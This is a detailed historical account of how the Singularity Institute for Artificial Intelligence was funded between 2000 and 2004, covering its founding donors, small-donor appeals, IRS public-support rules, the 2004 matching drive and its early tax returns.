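# How the Singularity Institute Was Funded, 2000–2004

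## The Atkinses' support, 2000–2002

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a US research nonprofit, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000. They wanted to bring about the Singularity, meaning the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and wanted it to go well for humanity. Until the end of 2004, SIAI relied on donations, first from the Atkinses and then also from small donors it reached through mailing lists. In 2004 it also raised money through a donor programme and a matching drive, in which large donors promised to match other donations up to a set amount.

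Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met on the Extropians email discussion list, which was popular with transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Both had taken part in it for several years before the founding, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on SIAI at the time. That copy dates the founding to 22 July 2000 and omits Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, gives 27 July and lists all three founders, with Sabine under her earlier surname, Stoeckel.

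On its tax returns, SIAI gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humanity. "Self-improving" referred to what he called a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself to become more intelligent, and use that added intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky saw this as a practical goal. He wrote "We're here to build the superintelligence" in a September 2000 mailing-list exchange, which Atkins joined as a director of the institute.

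The daily work was more modest. The Foresight Institute's 2001 notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, which Yudkowsky supplied to the nanotechnology organisation, described SIAI as analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity. Such analysis requires little more than a person with time to think and write.

### The cost estimate of January 2000

Yudkowsky estimated the cost of starting such an institute before it existed. His online announcement of 1 January 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), mentioned the estimate and introduced a long planning document. That document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), put the cost at about $100,000, but he wanted $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. The money would support two full-time programmers. One would write Flare, a new programming language, and Yudkowsky would begin on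 Aicore, the planned core of the AI. Legal fees for setting up a nonprofit would be perhaps $10,000, though he allowed for anything from $1,000 to $15,000.

He called his figures for the institute's growth guesstimates, even in their order of magnitude, and complained that he could find almost no financial histories of nonprofits online. His only point of comparison was the Foresight Institute, which had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999.

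Yudkowsky also described a cheaper version of the plan, which was to launch the effort with around $30,000 and hope that it attracted grants or individual donors. If it did not, the work could go back to being part-time. He expected his own contribution to shrink to "very part-time" before long unless somebody paid him to continue.

For funding, he looked to wealthy individuals, mostly from Silicon Valley, and to private foundations. He ruled out venture capital because he thought investors would insist on proprietary technology and would not accept that profit was a side effect. He did not count on small donors either, because he believed even charities that actively ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. The primary strategy was to find at least one donor rich enough that the institute would not have to worry about money.

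By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, partly because SIAI now existed and partly because he had come to think a small private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had assumed. The plan's sums are still the best available measure of what he thought the work needed when he was looking for a backer.

### The Research Fellowship

His backers were a couple he knew through a mailing list. Little is on record about their finances. The 2005 Wikipedia copy calls Brian Atkins an internet entrepreneur, and a later copy, *Singularity Institute* (2011), describes both of them that way. Neither names a company or a sale. No good source establishes that their money came from the internet boom of the late 1990s, or that the end of their support was connected to the crash that followed.

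The Atkinses supported Yudkowsky's Research Fellowship, the stipend that let him work full time for SIAI. When he lost their support, he wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002) that the stipend was $24,000 a year and that the couple had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. He guessed that replacing both would take about $32,000 a year, which implies that the housing was worth about $8,000 a year, though he gave no breakdown.

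The $32,000 a year was about a third of the $100,000 a year that he had wanted for two programmers in his plan of 2000. It was very close to the $30,000 in the cheap version of the plan, in which the project would start small in the hope of getting more. The Atkinses were individual donors of the kind he had hoped for, but they gave much less than he had hoped, and their money covered one person.

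SIAI needed a second person early on. In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told a programmer who had offered to help with part of the plan that work on Flare could not start until the project had at least one full-time person to run it. He was too busy with Friendly AI to do it himself. SIAI launched Flare that July under Dmitriy Myshkin and had dropped it by 2003. According to the 2005 Wikipedia copy, SIAI dropped it because it had concluded that creating a new programming language was the wrong approach to the problem. So a lack of money may explain why Flare started late, but it does not obviously explain why it failed.

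The Fellowship produced a good deal of writing. McCullagh (2001) reported in the Wired article *Making HAL Your Pal* that Yudkowsky had spent the previous eight months on a single essay, which means he started it soon after SIAI was founded. SIAI published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, a month after a shorter book on seed AI came out. In April 2002 he released a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a collection on general AI.

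SIAI did not take money from the public for much of that first year. On 8 April 2001, eight months after the founding, Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) that the institute had become a tax-exempt public charity and was "now accepting donations". In US tax law, a public charity is an organisation that draws enough of its support from the public to avoid the stricter rules for private foundations. Yudkowsky was already signing himself Research Fellow by September 2000. The Atkinses very probably funded the institute more or less alone during those eight months, although someone else may have made an early private gift.

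No known source gives a total for the couple's gifts. *SIAI—An Examination*, a later study of the institute's tax returns, lists grants to Yudkowsky for 2002 to 2004 but has no data for 2000 or 2001, when the Atkinses' support mattered most. If the stipend was $24,000 a year from the founding to the end of October 2002, it came to about $54,000 over 27 months. The housing, at Yudkowsky's valuation, was worth another $18,000, for a rough total of $72,000. Both the starting date and the constant rate are assumptions. The couple may also have paid other costs, such as the legal work of incorporation, so the true figure could well be higher.

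### Two funds and a self-imposed rule

SIAI could pay Yudkowsky only from its Fellowship fund, which held only gifts that donors had expressly released for his stipend. Donations sent without instructions went into a separate main fund.

The reason was that Yudkowsky was both a Research Fellow and a director. As a director, he shared responsibility for how the institute spent its money, so without such a rule he would have had a say in paying himself out of other people's general gifts. SIAI adopted the rule voluntarily, and Yudkowsky stressed that the law did not require it.

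He had anticipated this difficulty in the plan of 2000, where he complained that nonprofit law was biased against letting staff sit on the board and noted that California required employees to be a minority there. He wanted to employ the same people he most wanted as directors. SIAI incorporated in Georgia and made him a director anyway. The rule on the two funds gave donors some protection against the resulting conflict of interest.

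While the Atkinses were funding the institute, the rule caused no problems because they knew what their money was for. They also served on the board with Yudkowsky. In the plan, he had described a nightmare in which a board of funders loses its nerve just as the AI is ready to run. The Atkinses didn't lose their nerve, but they did run short of money.

### The withdrawal of November 2002

Brian Atkins announced the end of the couple's financial support in a mailing-list message in early November 2002. The original posting has not turned up, but Yudkowsky quoted its text at the head of his own message of 7 November. Atkins wrote that "a long series of personal financial issues", which he did not detail, meant he and Sabine could no longer support SIAI materially. He added that finances were the only reason and that they still thought the institute was well worth helping. Both would stay on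 the board and keep helping in non-financial ways. Yudkowsky's reply shows no sign of a quarrel, and the couple's decision to remain as directors makes one unlikely.

Atkins also tried to limit the alarm. He wrote that SIAI's plans should not change and that the donations in its main fund, which was still growing, were safe. The only effect, he wrote, would be that the Research Fellowship would need other funding.

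This was accurate bookkeeping, but it understated the loss. The Fellowship paid SIAI's only full-time employee. The 2005 Wikipedia copy counts Tyler Emerson, whom the institute hired as executive director in March 2004, as the second. It also describes Christian Rovner, who joined in 2002, as a full-time volunteer coordinator, but if Emerson was the second employee, Rovner was presumably a volunteer too. Without the Atkinses' money, SIAI could still keep its website, volunteers and savings, but it might lose the person who did the research.

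The rule on the two funds now began to matter, because SIAI had money in its main fund but could not use it to pay its unsalaried researcher unless donors agreed. The board could presumably have dropped the rule, since it was the institute's own. Yudkowsky instead restated it and asked anyone who wanted to support the Fellowship to say so when giving. This was honourable, and it left him more financially exposed than one would expect from the institute's total funds.

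The 2005 Wikipedia copy describes 2002 as SIAI's best year yet, with funding doubling every year since the founding. It gives no dollar figures, and SIAI, which began in mid-2000, had barely had time to double its funding twice. It also omits the founding donors' withdrawal that autumn. General donations to the main fund could easily have grown during the stipend crisis, however, because the stipend had a separate fund.

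Yudkowsky told readers that he was not in immediate jeopardy. One of SIAI's earlier major donors, whom he did not name, had made a stopgap gift to continue the Fellowship for four months from November, which would be $8,000 at the old rate. So the Atkinses had not been the institute's only substantial supporters, even if nobody else had made an ongoing commitment to fund the stipend.

In the same message he appealed for new funders. He said that about $32,000 a year would restore his old position. He could survive on $24,000, but without the free housing he probably couldn't travel to conferences.

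If no one came forward, he would keep working full time and live on his savings until they reached what he called a danger point. After that he would look for a job that left him enough mental energy for at least some work on the Singularity. He said he would count this as a failure, because the work could not realistically be done part-time. He had described much the same fallback in 2000 for a project that started on $30,000 and found no further backers. The stopgap money would last until the end of February 2003.

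## Appeals to small donors, 2001–2003

### Tax-exempt status

On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that SIAI had become a tax-exempt public charity. This made giving more attractive to American taxpayers who itemised their deductions, because they could now subtract gifts to SIAI from their taxable income. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manual, deductions for gifts to public charities are usually limited to half the donor's income, far more than a small donor would give. The list's readers abroad did not benefit from the deduction.

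Yudkowsky's message was a few lines long, linked to a donations page, and offered payment by cheque or PayPal. In the version he gave the Foresight Institute, he added credit cards and reminded readers of a Singularity interest group meeting at that weekend's Foresight Gathering. Neither message included a fundraising target or a planned use for the money. Both went to people who were likely to know his work already, so the first appeal reached a sympathetic audience but probably not a large one.

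### "Why Small Donations Matter"

SIAI made a fuller case for small gifts eighteen months later. On 1 October 2002, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) listed a page called "Why Small Donations Matter" among the site's new material, along with a set of frequently asked questions and 12 short introductory articles. The Atkinses' withdrawal became public about five weeks later. The directors may have expected it, but there is no evidence that they wrote the page because of it. The page was a change from Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, in which he had not counted on small donors at all.

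The page's original text has not been found. SIAI was still using the page in May 2004. Emerson (2004), its new executive director, linked to it that month in *The SIAI Voice* as "Why Even Small Donations Matter". Just above the link, he asked that "each in-principle supporter become a regular donor", whether they could give $10 or $1,000.

An SIAI fundraising text in circulation by 2011 listed, as its fifth reason for small gifts, that under US tax law they let the institute accept more from its major supporters without endangering its status as a public charity. That text may be based on the 2002 page. The tax rule applied to SIAI then too, but it is not clear that the original page used it as an argument.

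### The public support test

A charity that gets nearly all its money from one or two patrons can lose its public charity status and become a private foundation, which must pay tax on its investment income. The Treasury regulation *Definition of section 170(b)(1)(A) organization*, in a version last updated in February 2004, sets out the test for avoiding this. Its worked examples date from the 1970s, so the basic calculation was probably the same throughout SIAI's early years.

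The charity adds up its total support over four tax years, including gifts, grants, membership fees and investment income, but not volunteers' time or income from its charitable work, such as admission fees. It then works out how much of that total came from the public. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the four-year total, but any excess stays in the total.

The 2% limit applies to companies and private foundations as well as individuals. Grants from government bodies and most other public charities count in full. According to the IRS manual, a husband and wife count as one donor, so the Atkinses shared a single 2% allowance.

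A charity passes if public support is at least one third of its total support, and fails if that share is below 10%. If it passes based on the four previous years, it keeps its status for the current year and the next.

In an invented example, one patron gives a charity $80,000 of its $100,000, and small donors give the other $20,000, none of them more than the $2,000 limit. Only $2,000 of the patron's gifts counts as public support. With the small donors' $20,000, public support totals $22,000, or 22%, which is enough to avoid outright failure but less than one third.

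With the same patron, small donors would have to give about $36,500 for public support to reach one third of the total. The total would then be $116,500, and $2,330 of the patron's gift (2% of the total) would count as public support, bringing public support to $38,830. In general, small donors alongside a single patron have to give about 31.3% of the total to reach one third, because the patron's gift counts for the other 2%. To reach the 10% minimum, they need to give only 8%, or about $7,000 in this example.

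In a charity this small, the limit can also apply to people of modest means. If the total over four years is $100,000, a supporter who gives $50 a month will exceed the $2,000 limit before the four years end.

If a charity gets between 10% and one third of its support from the public, the IRS judges it on its general character. The charity has to keep trying to attract public support. A new charity may start with the people most likely to provide seed money, which would cover SIAI's appeals to transhumanist mailing lists. The IRS also makes allowance for charities in specialised fields that appeal to few people. It gives credit for a board that represents the public rather than a few donors, but SIAI was weak on this point because its board included its two founding donors and the man whose stipend they paid. A research institute can also get credit for scholarly studies if it publishes them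 regularly and universities or the public use them widely.

If a new charity seemed likely to attract broad support, the IRS could give it an advance ruling and treat it as a public charity until the ruling expired, however much public support it actually received. For a charity whose first tax year was shorter than eight months, the ruling could last three tax years, or six if the charity asked for an extension when it applied.

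One of the regulation's examples is close to SIAI's case. A charity founded in July reports by calendar year and gets the extension. The IRS waits until the end of the charity's sixth tax year and then tests all six years together. For SIAI, founded in July 2000, the sixth tax year would have ended on 31 December 2005.

SIAI almost certainly had an advance ruling. The IRS would not give a new charity a definitive ruling until it had completed a tax year of at least eight months, and in April 2001 SIAI was barely more than eight months old. It is unknown whether SIAI asked for the extension. If it did not, and it reported by calendar year, its grace period expired at the end of 2002, less than two months after the Atkinses' withdrawal.

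The IRS (2008) has since abolished advance rulings and lengthened the measuring period to five years. Those five years now include the current one (IRS, *Advance ruling process elimination*), so a present-day description of the test does not fit SIAI's early finances.

SIAI's 2002 score is hard to estimate without its donor records. Under the earlier assumptions, the Atkinses' stipend payments came to roughly $54,000. If they had been the only large donors, small donors would have had to give about $24,600 over the same period for SIAI to reach one third. There were other major donors, so the actual calculation was more complicated. The couple's withdrawal would have made the test easier to pass over time, because gifts from other people would make up more of the total.

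### The appeal of November 2002

In his appeal of 7 November 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that the chance of a foundation grant had improved because SIAI now had a specific subproject that needed money immediately. He still expected little from the large foundations. He wrote that most of them defined their interests too narrowly for a "maverick, category-defying" project like SIAI. Their funding cycles were also so long that money would take many months to arrive, and his stopgap funding would last only four. He also thought their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to each other.

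He preferred small foundations and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. One or two founders often controlled these and could decide quickly without answering to anybody. He asked readers where he could find lists of them.

He also wanted suggestions of larger foundations, but only from people who had read the grant criteria and found an unusually good fit. He gave Ashoka, which supports social entrepreneurs, as an example of a good prospect. He had already asked someone to consider nominating him, and he begged readers not to spoil his chances by flooding Ashoka with nominations. There is no record of whether the nomination went ahead.

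He thought individuals were the most likely source of funding. He asked readers for the names of people who were both reachable and interested, which excluded Bill Gates, and encouraged them to approach their own friends directly. He would accept one-time or ongoing contributions toward all or part of the stipend.

Small donors could, in principle, have funded the Fellowship. A stipend of $24,000 a year is $2,000 a month, which 20 people could cover by giving $100 a month each, or 200 people by giving $10. But they would have to keep giving and designate the money for the Fellowship. One rich supporter would have been far simpler, and most of the appeal is about finding one. The tax rules favored many small donors, since almost none of a single patron's money would count as public support.

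### Credentials and academic funding

The main criticism came within hours from Hal Finney, a cryptographer. He replied to Yudkowsky that the interruption was a good time to list what had been achieved in the last year or two, compare it with the original goals, and set new goals for the next 12 to 24 months. Finney said anyone thinking of funding Yudkowsky would want to see this.

Finney also repeated the advice to get a university degree, which Yudkowsky had rejected before. He wrote that credentials, sadly, often counted for more than the quality of a person's ideas. The nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler had also had to get a degree. Finney realised that this would look like a detour to someone who still hoped for the Singularity by 2008, but he had never found that date credible.

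Yudkowsky gave his fullest known answer on academic work the next day, in reply to Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and transhumanist. Sandberg had argued that a paper is unlikely to convince anyone on its own, because readers judge it by the research it cites and builds on. He added that a community of researchers would offer criticism and develop ideas that Yudkowsky didn't have time to work on. Sandberg feared that Yudkowsky would end up like Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, working for decades in relative isolation. Someone in the mainstream might then have the same idea and get the funding and the postdocs.

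Yudkowsky replied that he needed the theory to be right and enough people who understood it to help build a seed AI, but that he did not need to convince the field. He thought that persuading academics in general would take experimental evidence, and that no amount of writing could replace it.

He was willing to publish some academic work. He had spent months on *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, partly because he felt he owed something to the science he had drawn on. It was still only an online preprint because the book it belonged to was behind schedule. He was also tentatively considering a journal paper on the evolutionary psychology of general intelligence, which he expected to bring a few interested readers and a little prestige. It would take a couple of months away from developing SIAI and working out Friendly AI, and he would write it if that seemed the most valuable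 use of his time. If seed AI ever needed an academic defence, he thought a sympathetic person with a doctorate could take over the job and collect the citations.

This is a reasonable answer to Sandberg, but it addresses only part of what Finney had said. A list of achievements and goals would have taken a day or two, not months. Yudkowsky's estimate of a paper's value also left out its possible effect on funders, which was Finney's point. Two months of the Fellowship cost about $4,000, so on money alone, a paper would have paid for itself if it raised the chance of a one-year grant of $24,000 by about 17 percentage points. One paper may not have had that much effect, but the possibility was worth considering when money was about to run out.

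Yudkowsky had a better case against the degree. It would have taken years, and his funding was due to run out in February.

The argument resumed in October 2004 on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started in 2000, in a thread about donating to SIAI. Robin Lee Powell, a list member, had written that the academic route was mostly closed because Yudkowsky had no PhD. Jeff Medina disagreed. He pointed out that many respected journals and conferences hide the author's identity from reviewers, and said that the others did not reject good papers because the author had no doctorate either. He also said that a record of good work mattered more than any degree for research posts, and cited Freeman Dyson, who spent his career as a physics professor without a PhD.

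Medina added that if the missing doctorate did become a problem, Yudkowsky could get one. PhD students received living stipends, so he might be better off as a student than living on donations. Outside the United States he could avoid two years of coursework, and a few universities, such as the University of Technology, Sydney, awarded the degree for work already published.

Medina was right that nothing barred Yudkowsky from publishing, but Yudkowsky's objection in 2002 had been about time. The student stipend was the more interesting suggestion, because it would have replaced donors' money with a university's. However, Medina did not discuss the fact that doctoral programmes normally expect a first degree, which Yudkowsky did not have.

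### Donations in 2003

Much less is known about 2003 than about the years on either side. No donor list or campaign total for that year has turned up. SIAI filed a tax return for every year from 2000, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. For 2003 it used Form 990-EZ, a short return then open only to tax-exempt organisations with gross receipts under $100,000. Donations that year were therefore below $100,000, and probably far below.

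*SIAI—An Examination*, a later study of the returns, reports that SIAI took in more than it spent in 2003 and made a grant to Yudkowsky for AI research. According to the returns, no "public funds" went into his grants. Since the Fellowship money also came from donors, this presumably refers to the rule that kept general donations out of his stipend.

The surplus means that SIAI got through its first full year without the Atkinses' money and without drawing on its savings. It is weaker evidence about the Fellowship, because a grant in 2003 could in principle have been no more than the last two months of the stopgap, about $4,000. Yudkowsky was still SIAI's Research Fellow in 2004, so he either found more support or lived partly on his savings, as he had said he would. The earliest donor list found so far covers March and April 2004.

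## The donor programme and matching drive of 2004

SIAI began asking for money on a schedule after Tyler Emerson became its executive director in March 2004. Its earlier known appeals were single mailing-list messages and a few web pages. On 18 May Emerson sent the SL4 list the first issue of a bulletin planned to go to subscribers every other month. In it he thanked donors by name, announced a matching drive and directed readers to a revised donations page, where they could set up monthly or yearly donations.

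One of his specialities was "relationship fundraising", which means keeping in touch with supporters so that they go on giving, instead of approaching them only when money runs short. The bulletin fits that description, since besides the thanks it had news of the research, a list of volunteers and a request for comments.

Emerson told potential donors that greater intelligence would make every other humanitarian problem easier to solve, including Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. He argued that money spent on creating it safely would therefore do more good than money spent on any one of them, and called this a rare opportunity for "rational philanthropy". The argument holds only if SIAI's research brought safe AI closer, and as evidence of that he could offer only a progress report. He wrote that the design for the AI was close to completion, but that a great deal of work remained on the theory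 of how to make it Friendly.

He also linked to a page on SIAI's accomplishments, which partly met Hal Finney's request from 2002. But he gave no figures for the institute's savings or running costs, so readers could not judge how badly it needed the money.

The two-monthly schedule probably did not last the year. According to *Yudkowsky*, the 2005 copy of SIAI's Wikipedia article, the institute started a quarterly newsletter, the *Singularity Update*, in December.

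### The donors of March and April

Emerson listed nine donors for March and April 2004:

| Donor | Gift |
|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month |
| David Hansen | $100 a month |
| Jason Abu-Aitah | $10 a month |
| Aaron McBride | $10 a month |
| Ashley Thomas | $10 a month |
| Anonymous | $200 |
| Michael Wilson | $200 |

The total was $8,880 if the monthly donors had paid once by the end of April, and $9,160 if they had paid twice. Either way, Evans gave more than three quarters of it, and he and Rauhala together gave about 90%. That share is higher than the 80% Yudkowsky had expected from large donors in his plan of 2000, but one large gift can dominate a period as short as two months.

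The five monthly donors gave a total of $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, which was 14% of a $24,000 stipend. Joachim and Hansen gave most of it. The other three gave $10 a month each, which together would have covered five or six days of Yudkowsky's stipend a year. At the average gift of $56 a month, SIAI would have needed 36 monthly donors to cover the whole stipend.

SIAI could plan around regular gifts. Evans's $7,000 equalled three and a half months of the stipend, but he was not obliged to give again. The size of his gift was also a problem under the public support test. For all $7,000 to fall within the 2% limit, SIAI's four-year total would have had to reach $350,000, far more than it probably raised.

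Emerson's list does not separate gifts to the Fellowship fund from general donations, so it is also unclear whether any of this money went to pay Yudkowsky.

The list is a poor test of Emerson's methods, because these people gave before he sent out the bulletin in mid-May. Some were also already close to the institute. Michael Wilson, for example, is probably the British software engineer of that name whom SIAI announced as an associate researcher on 1 June.

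Two of the nine went on to give much more. In early 2010 Evans and Joachim were among five sponsors who put up $100,000 to match other gifts, according to Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. The following winter Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, offered to match up to $125,000, according to Timelines. MIRI now lists Evans, a co-founder of Linc Global, as one of ten donors, out of nearly 4,500 since 2000, who have each given at least $500,000. His gift of spring 2004 is the earliest on record, though he may have given before. His continued support was worth more to the institute than everything else on the list.

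### The Canadian branch

In 2004 Michael Roy Ames, a volunteer whom Emerson had thanked in May, formed a Canadian branch, SIAI-CA, so that Canadian donors could get tax relief. The Canada Revenue Agency had recognised the branch as a charitable organisation by November 2005, according to the 2005 Wikipedia copy.

The month of that recognition is not known, so Canadians may not have been able to claim tax relief on gifts to the 2004 drive. No figure for the branch's donations has been found either. The Canadian branch made sense for an institute that found its supporters on international mailing lists, but it did not help those in Britain or the rest of Europe.

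### The matching drive

Emerson named the drive the "Challenge Grant Challenge". SIAI would first seek pledges totalling $10,000 from major donors. Everyone else would then have 90 days to give, and the major donors would match those gifts up to the $10,000. If the plan worked, the drive would raise $20,000.

All of the money was for what Emerson called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. $20,000 would last ten months at the old stipend of $24,000 a year, or seven and a half months at the $32,000 Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2002.

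SIAI's policy was not to start building an AI that could endanger humanity until it had proved that the result would be good for everyone. The theory of Friendly AI therefore had to come first, so SIAI had a reason to raise money for Yudkowsky, who was working on it, before raising money for programmers. Appealing specifically for his salary also avoided the difficulty with the two funds, since anyone who gave had presumably agreed to pay it.

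Joachim, already the largest monthly donor, made the first pledge, promising $2,000. That was a fifth of the match and more than his monthly gifts added up to in a year.

A match encourages people to give by the deadline, because each dollar brings in another. How much extra it raises depends partly on whether the matching donors would have given the money anyway. Joachim might well have given some of his $2,000 without a drive. Emerson did not say what would happen to the pledges if too few people gave to match them in full.

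SIAI raised much more than its target. The drive ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to the 2005 Wikipedia copy. No announcement of the result by SIAI itself has been found. *Singularity Institute*, the 2011 copy, gives the same figure, but it is a later version of the same article, so it doesn't independently confirm the amount. Neither copy names the matching donors, and Joachim is the only one known.

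It is also unclear whether the $35,000 includes the match. If it does and the match stayed at $10,000, other donors gave $25,000, two and a half times what they needed to claim the full match. If it does and SIAI found enough money to match every gift, they gave $17,500. If it excludes a $10,000 match, the drive raised $45,000 in total.

The total more likely than not includes the match. Emerson's $20,000 target included both the donations and the match, and the 2011 copy counts a later drive the same way.

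SIAI also had more publicity than usual that summer. On 14 July, two days before the release of the film *I, Robot*, it launched AsimovLaws.com, a website that criticised the use of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to make AI moral. Slashdot, a popular technology news site, linked to it. In August SIAI sponsored TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference, where it could meet likely donors. The website or the conference may have helped the drive, but without a list of donors it is impossible to tell whether the money came from new supporters or from a few people like Evans.

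At $24,000 a year, $35,000 would pay Yudkowsky for about 17 months, and at $32,000 for about 13. If SIAI started spending it in November 2004 and spent it only on his pay, it would have run out between December 2005 and April 2006. In November 2002, he could count on four months of pay.

### The October appeal

By 22 October 2004 SL4 had a thread called "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow". Its opening message has not been found, so its argument for giving is unknown. The title suggests a deadline, most likely that of the matching drive. If the drive began in the last week of July and ran for its planned 90 days, it would have closed between 22 and 29 October.

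The only recorded objection came from Medina, who suggested that Yudkowsky might do better on university money than on donations. He did not dispute that the research was worth funding. University money would not have replaced donations that autumn, because a doctoral student who applied in October would normally wait until the following year for a stipend. Yudkowsky would have needed money to live on until then, and the drive's $35,000 would have covered that.

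On 14 October, SIAI announced an advisory board whose first members were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Christine Peterson, a vice president of the Foresight Institute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing, joined later that year. Yudkowsky had no degree, but the advisers lent the institute some academic standing, and a cautious donor could now see that people with reputations to lose were willing to be associated with it.

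### Peter Thiel's match

SIAI moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in February 2005. According to the 2005 Wikipedia copy, dozens of its donors and supporters lived there, and the move was a strategic advantage. Ten months later the institute held a much larger matching drive. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the investment firm Clarium Capital, offered to match donations up to $100,000. According to Timelines, the drive lasted from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and used up the whole match, so it raised $200,000 in total.

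Thiel's limit was $100,000, ten times the match SIAI had planned in 2004, and he put up all of it himself. He was the kind of donor Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2000, a rich individual from Silicon Valley. But other donors had to give $100,000 for SIAI to receive the full match, and they had probably given $25,000 or less in 2004.

The 2004 drive was meant to keep one researcher at work. According to *Singularity Institute*, SIAI planned to use the $200,000 to hire more full-time staff, add a second full-time research fellowship and organise the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford.

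## What the tax filings show and what the money could pay for

MIRI lists a tax return for every year from 2000, but few figures from the early returns are available. The American news organisation ProPublica offers the returns for 2001 to 2004 as downloads on its nonprofit database page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, but the figures it has extracted start in 2010. The best guide to the early returns is *SIAI—An Examination*, which Brandon Reinhart wrote in 2011 after working through the returns for 2002 to 2009.

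Reinhart had no connection with SIAI and had never donated to it. He was not quite neutral, since he had pledged to pay for someone to attend one of its courses, and in the end he decided to give more. But he listed the errors he found in the returns and promised to correct his own.

The table combines his findings with the size limits for the form SIAI used. A blank cell means that no reliable figure is available.

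| Year | Form | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Grants to Yudkowsky | Year-end net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 990-EZ | Under $100,000 | Under $100,000 | | | |
| 2001 | | | | | | Under $32,450 |
| 2002 | 990-EZ | Under $100,000 | Under $100,000 | Less than revenue | Paid, amount unknown | Under $32,450 |
| 2003 | 990-EZ | Under $100,000 | Under $100,000 | Less than revenue | Paid, amount unknown | Under $32,450 |
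| 2004 | 990-EZ | Under $100,000 | Under $100,000 | Less than revenue | Paid, amount unknown | $32,450 |

Only the last cell contains an actual figure. The others are limits based on the form's rules and on Reinhart's finding that SIAI ran a surplus every year from 2002 to 2004.

### The short form and its limits

A charity filing the two-page Form 990-EZ entered its contributions, total revenue, grants, salaries and total expenses, and calculated its surplus or deficit for the year. It added that result to its opening net assets to get the year-end figure. It also had to list its officers and directors, with their hours and pay.

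According to the IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2001), only organisations with gross receipts under $100,000 and year-end assets under $250,000 could use the short form, Form 990-EZ. The IRS's *Short Form Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2002) gives the same limits. The only source for 2004 is pdfFiller, a vendor of online forms. It is a weak source, but it gives the same limits, and they are unlikely to have changed since 2002. Timelines also cites a Form 990-EZ for 2000, when the limits were presumably the same.

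Because SIAI was funded by donations, its gross receipts were practically the same as its revenue. It therefore took in less than $300,000 in total over the three years from 2002 to 2004. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had wanted $300,000 available at the start to fund two programmers for three years.

Yudkowsky had once hoped for far more money. In a March 1999 mailing-list message, he wrote that "a few $M in seed money" could create a foundation to turn his AI design into code. The foundation would hire him, perhaps a few others, and someone to ask Silicon Valley tycoons for funding. It would also recruit programmers through an open-source website, in numbers he compared to the Manhattan Project. At less than $100,000 a year, SIAI would have needed more than 20 years to raise even $2 million.

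SIAI's minimum income is harder to estimate. Charities whose gross receipts were normally $25,000 or less did not have to file a return. SIAI filed every year, which suggests it received more than that, but smaller charities could also file. The gifts Emerson listed for March and April 2004 totaled at least $8,880, and the matching drive raised $35,000, so SIAI received at least about $44,000 that year if all the drive's money had arrived by December. SIAI filed the full Form 990 for 2005, probably because its receipts had reached $100,000.

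The figures also leave out some of the Atkinses' help. The full Form 990 had a line for donated services and free use of property, though charities could not count these as revenue. The short form had no such line, so the housing the couple gave Yudkowsky, worth about $8,000 a year, probably does not appear on the returns.

### The balance at the end of 2004

According to Reinhart, the 2004 return lists a year-end balance of $32,445.76, when the correct sum would be $32,450.41. He gives the difference as $4.86, but it is $4.65.

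That slip is trivial, but he also places the mistake on line 18, which on the 2001 form was the surplus or deficit for the year, while year-end net assets were on line 21. If line 18 is right, SIAI added $32,450 to its savings in 2004, and its total savings were larger than that.

The sum is almost certainly the year-end total, not the surplus for 2004. Reinhart found that the mistaken figure matched the balance sheet, which had no line for a yearly surplus, and that the correct figure appeared as the opening balance for 2005. The surplus and the total could be equal only if SIAI had started 2004 with nothing, which is unlikely after surpluses in both 2002 and 2003.

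Unless SIAI started 2002 in debt or made some unusual adjustment, its three surpluses cannot have totaled more than $32,450, or about $10,800 a year on average. Its savings when the Atkinses withdrew must also have been modest. Even if the board had dropped its rule and let Yudkowsky draw on the main fund, the money would probably have lasted him little more than a year.

The balance is also smaller than the $35,000 from the matching drive. If all of that money had come in and SIAI had paid Yudkowsky $4,000 of it for November and December, $31,000 would have remained. Only about $1,450 of the balance would then have been other money, including the main fund that Brian Atkins had described as growing two years earlier. SIAI may have spent its general savings by then, perhaps on Emerson's pay. Some of the drive's money may also have arrived late or gone to Yudkowsky before November.

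At the old rate of $24,000 a year, $32,450 would cover Yudkowsky's stipend for about 16 months, but not if SIAI also had to pay an executive director from it. SIAI's finances improved quickly after that. Its 2006 return has an opening balance of $95,105. Based on the previous return, however, Reinhart expected $165,284 and suspected that SIAI had left some expenses out of its 2005 accounts.

### Surpluses and an insecure stipend

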